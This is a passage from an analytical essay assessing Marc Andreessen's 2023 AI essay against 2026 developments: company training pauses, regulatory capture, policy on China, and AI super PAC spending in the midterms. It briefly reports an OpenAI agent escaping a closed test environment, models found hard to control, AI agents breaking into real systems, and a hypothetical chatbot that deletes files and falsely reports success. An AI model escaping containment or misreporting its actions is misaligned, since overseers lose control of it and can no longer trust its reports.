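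To support his charge of a cult, Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society "after which all things will be changed", and inserts references to AI in brackets. The first half of the definition also fits his own essay fairly well, since he expects AI to transform society and ends by calling the people who build it heroes.

Andreessen's complaint about rhetoric is stronger, and some people who take the risk seriously agree with him. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He thought they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He may well have had in mind Yudkowsky's willingness to have governments bomb a data centre. Yudkowsky was describing how states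 might enforce an international agreement, not inviting readers to commit violence, but anyone who asks governments to risk a war still needs very strong evidence.

But Amodei also wrote that many people had thought soberly about AI's dangers for years. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 said only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Andreessen concentrated on the most extreme proposals and so avoided arguing with the moderate ones.

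### Watching what they do

Andreessen rightly found it odd that the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of extinction from AI while building it as fast as they could. "Watch their actions, not their words," he advised. Readers can do so in late November 2026.

On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Those who knew the models best feared that executives would put profits first.

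These were also just words, and most of the speakers were anonymous. But they fit poorly with Andreessen's theory about claiming credit for the sin, because anonymous speakers get no credit and a halt to training could cost them a lot of money.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in public on 30 November, when they called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also disclosed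 that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost". That disclosure is more relevant to Andreessen's argument than the proposed limits are.

Anthropic announced the same day that it had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Some headlines exaggerated the step. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026),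 for example, suggested that the company was holding back a finished product. The delay was not a halt to AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)
 called "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause, arguing instead that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. Nolan reported that its shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. Because investors rewarded the delay, it is weak evidence of sacrifice, though Anthropic could not have been sure beforehand how they would react. Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out then that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the danger graver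 than Amodei admits, and objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and encouraging others to race too.

AI companies now do a little of what their warnings would require, but they mostly keep building. Someone who sincerely fears a technology may still build it if she thinks a more reckless rival will otherwise build it first, though Andreessen could take the companies' conduct as evidence that they never meant their warnings. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Andreessen uses the same reasoning when he argues that the West must beat China.

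## What did the essay want governments to do, and what came of it?

Andreessen wanted governments to let companies build AI as fast as they could, and to use AI themselves against criminals and China. Based on the Baptists and bootleggers model, he expected most AI laws to backfire even if their supporters meant well.

### Baptists, bootleggers and investors

The economist Bruce Yandle named the "bootleggers and Baptists" model in 1983. He had in mind American bans on Sunday liquor sales, which let bootleggers sell liquor while the shops were shut. Andreessen adds that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

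His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the law and are now "much, much larger". He predicts that AI will also end up with regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain, and a government-protected cartel.

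The banking example is weaker than it sounds. The assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022, but they were about a seventh of the country's annual output on both dates. The big banks also fought much of the law, which made them hold more capital. Small banks did complain that compliance cost them more for their size, and the same concern applies to AI. OpenAI could easily afford a $5 million licence, but that fee could put a startup with ten employees out of business.

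The model also applies to people who profit from the absence of a rule. Andreessen's firm makes money when AI companies grow quickly with few legal costs, so he could be the bootlegger of deregulation, with sincere believers in free speech and open research as his Baptists. Jacobs similarly wrote in his notes on the essay that Andreessen gets paid more the more AI succeeds, yet never examines his own motives.

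Jacobs was angriest about Andreessen's link to a Stanford page. Andreessen included it where he writes that a cynic would count people as bootleggers if universities and think tanks pay them "to attack AI". Jacobs followed the link and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had studied AI's benefits and dangers and reported both. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, Andreessen's description was "a plain old lie". It was unfair, but Jacobs could not know whether Andreessen meant to deceive anyone.

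Andreessen's conflict of interest is a reason to check what he says and look for what he leaves out, but it does not make him wrong or insincere. His interests also conflicted with each other. His firm had bought shares in OpenAI, which stood to gain from the cartel he warned against, while he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its AI models and had much to lose from limits on open-source AI.

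His prediction of regulatory capture has not come true so far. Congress never passed the licensing system that Altman asked for in May 2023, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later joined Andreessen in funding a campaign for light regulation. Anthropic now fits the bootlegger's role better, since it sells AI and pays for advocacy of stricter rules. But rules that cover only the largest developers would burden Anthropic more than any startup.

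### Who decides what AI may say?

On hate speech and misinformation, Andreessen concedes that every country bans some content and that no platform can run without restrictions. But he calls the slippery slope from such limits to wide censorship "an inevitability", and he expects the fight over what AI is allowed to say to matter far more than the one over social media.

Andreessen treats "AI alignment" as the name of this censorship project, and Patel said that he was conflating the two. A chatbot that writes a racist joke on request has obeyed its user, whereas no speech code would stop a chatbot from disobeying its user by deleting the user's files and reporting that all went well. Researchers who worried about extinction were already using the term "alignment" in 2014, but Andreessen thinks it came into use recently, when attention moved from extinction to social harm.

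The two subjects do overlap in practice. Companies use much the same training methods to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse them, so whoever controls the training can decide what it tells many people. China's government already requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Andreessen had good reason to ask whose values a model should follow.

But restrictions on speech do not inevitably expand. In January 2025, while Andreessen was on its board, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Jacobs made the more basic complaint that Andreessen never says whether AI will damage society. He added that if every power that could be abused were ruled out, there could be no laws.

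### Crimes that cannot wait for a trial

Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he proposes using existing law and AI-powered defence to stop them. He writes that he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't already illegal.

In June 2023, no federal criminal law covered publishing AI-made nude images of a real adult without her consent, and many states had none either. Congress made it a crime in 2025 with the Take It Down Act. Andreessen had allowed for such gaps by saying that if a new bad use appears, "we ban that use". That approach is tolerable when the harm builds up one case at a time, although two years is a long time for victims to wait.

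Punishment works best when the police can find the offender and the offender fears prison, as most fraudsters do. A terrorist who expects to die does not fear prison, and a foreign intelligence service will rarely face a court, so Andreessen has to rely on defence against them.

How good the defence must be depends on how much damage one success does. Suppose defenders stop 99% of attacks and each attack is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

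1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A defense that stops 99% of attacks is good enough for a bank, which can refund the customer and fix the flaw, but it is disastrous if each attack is an attempt to start a pandemic.

AI could have done little to speed up the design of Moderna's COVID vaccine, which the company settled within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine only in December, after trials, and by then more than 1.5 million people had died. AI might help more with early detection, or with filters and masks that work against any airborne germ, but somebody would have to build and install those before an attack.

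Defenders have better prospects in software, where a fix can reach millions of machines in a day. A company can also give defenders a new model some weeks before selling it to everyone else, so that they find the security holes first. That head start depends on the company holding the model back. When a developer releases a powerful open-source model, attackers get it on the same day as defenders, and nobody can recall it. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever", which weakens his own defence plan in cases where an attacker can move first.

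Andreessen rejects a ban because, he argues, AI is only mathematics and code, and stopping it would require a world government to monitor every computer. This is a fair objection to banning all AI, but companies train the strongest models on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are much easier to find than code. The United States had been restricting exports of such chips to China since October 2022, eight months before the essay, without the kind of surveillance he described.

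Jacobs asked who would build the defences, since governments usually provide protection against cyberattacks and germs, and Andreessen otherwise wants to keep governments out of AI. He suspected that Andreessen welcomes the state as a paying customer and objects to it only as a regulator. The plan gives governments work to do, but it gives nobody the authority to delay a dangerous release while the defenders get ready.

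### Beating China

Andreessen most fears that China will dominate AI and spread its methods of control through the 5G networks it powers, its foreign loans, and consumer apps such as TikTok. Many people who reject the rest of his argument partly share this fear. China's government has used cameras and face recognition to watch the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, and cheaper AI would let any government watch more people with fewer officials.

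Whether the West should build AI "as fast and hard as we possibly can" depends on the risks of haste. If racing makes each side more likely to lose control of its systems, the winner could end up worse off than if both had gone slower. Andreessen leaves out that risk because he has already dismissed the danger. Anyone who doubts his dismissal, particularly after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, has to weigh the risk of losing control against the risk of losing the race.

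His support for open-source AI also fits poorly with "We win, they lose", since China's army can download an open American model as easily as a student can. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and also "a profound gift to the world". Both descriptions are reasonable, but calling a Chinese model a gift to the world is hard to reconcile with the view that China must lose.

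### From five points to a political programme

Andreessen ends the essay with a five-point policy plan: freedom for big companies, for startups and for open-source AI, joint work by governments and companies on defence, and a national effort to beat China. He says startups should get no government assistance, and the work on defence should extend to problems such as malnutrition, disease and climate change. He wants Western AI to dominate everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

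In October 2023 Andreessen published a broader and angrier essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His list of enemies included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". In a New York Times column, *The Chief Ideologist of the Silicon Valley Elite Has Some Strange Ideas*, Ezra Klein (2023) called the outlook "reactionary futurism".

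Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a friendlier reply, *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it harms people, but he thought AI was different enough from earlier inventions to need unusual care. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better vaccines and more secure software, ahead of those that favour attack. Andreessen proposes something similar for defence, but Buterin's main concern is the order in which technologies arrive.

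The firm took up party politics the next year. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they call Little Tech. They wanted American technological supremacy treated as a political issue equal to any other. They endorsed Donald Trump the same month, July 2024. They said they would support any candidate who backed the agenda, and they objected to the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust.

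Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubted that account. He pointed out that Andreessen had long sat on the board of Meta, which is not known for helping small companies, and that the two men spent a lot of the podcast explaining their choice complaining that Biden would not meet them. Masnick concluded that they wanted access and power. Their complaints do show that they cared about access, but they would also have needed it to lobby for a policy they sincerely believed in.

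Trump did much of what the plan asked for. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. He also appointed as a senior adviser on AI Sriram Krishnan, who had until then been a partner at a16z.

The states were harder to influence. In 2024 a16z campaigned against a California bill that would have made developers of models costing over $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An administration can do this without Congress, but it cannot repeal those laws by itself.

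Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of state rules that companies argue could slow them down. Fifty different rulebooks would be hardest on small companies, and a single national law would solve this. Blocking state laws before Congress has agreed on a national one would leave most of the field without rules, which is closer to what Andreessen asked for in 2023.

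### What the money bought

In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

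Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the super PAC $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). All the money the super PAC itself raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from a16z and its two founders, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). The network said by then that it had raised more than $140 million in all, including affiliated groups.

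A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies.

The biggest fight came in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future wanted to frighten other legislators away from the subject, it may have succeeded, but it did not replace a supporter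 of regulation with an opponent.

After that the network grew cautious. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. A research director at Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres.

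The results in November were poor for Andreessen's side:

| Race | Money from Leading the Future's network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Most of about $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), shared with a group that promotes data centres | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Lost |
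| Florida, 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |

Sataua reports the two groups' South Carolina spending as a single total, so "most" in the table is a guess, and the network's share may have been smaller. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money in that race. The winner, Democrat Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline".

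Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had its own reasons to say so, and it lost races too. In Florida, it spent $857,426 on the Republican who lost to Moskowitz. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Many of the Republicans on both networks' lists might therefore have lost regardless of the spending.

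Overall win rates don't help much in judging such groups, because they include races the group's candidate was already likely to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

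The clearest result on AI that night was on data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on extinction or state AI laws. Still, Andreessen's plan needs a great many data centres, and local opposition could slow it more than any of the laws his super PAC was fighting.

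### Andreessen and the public in 2026

His firm's summaries of three interviews show Andreessen as hopeful about AI as before, though more patient. In April, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people make the world messy. In 2023 he had expected AI's progress to accelerate "very quickly from here – if we let it".

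Andreessen remained optimistic about where AI is heading. In May, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed the public's fear of automation and surveillance in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, and Andreessen maintained that AI's long-term effect would be overwhelmingly positive. The next month, Malice and Andreessen (2026) discussed similar topics in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, and Andreessen again expected AI to expand what people can do rather than replace them. Neither summary mentions him backing away from the claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has created.

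Most Americans disagree with Andreessen about the speed of AI development and think it is too fast. Sledge reports that public outrage over data centres and the threat to jobs soared before the midterms. Some of the people who want AI to slow down may share Andreessen's hopes and just want more time. He could also call the outrage another moral panic. But he appealed to majority opinion himself in 2023, when he told people who wanted to restrict AI's speech that most of the world did not agree with them.
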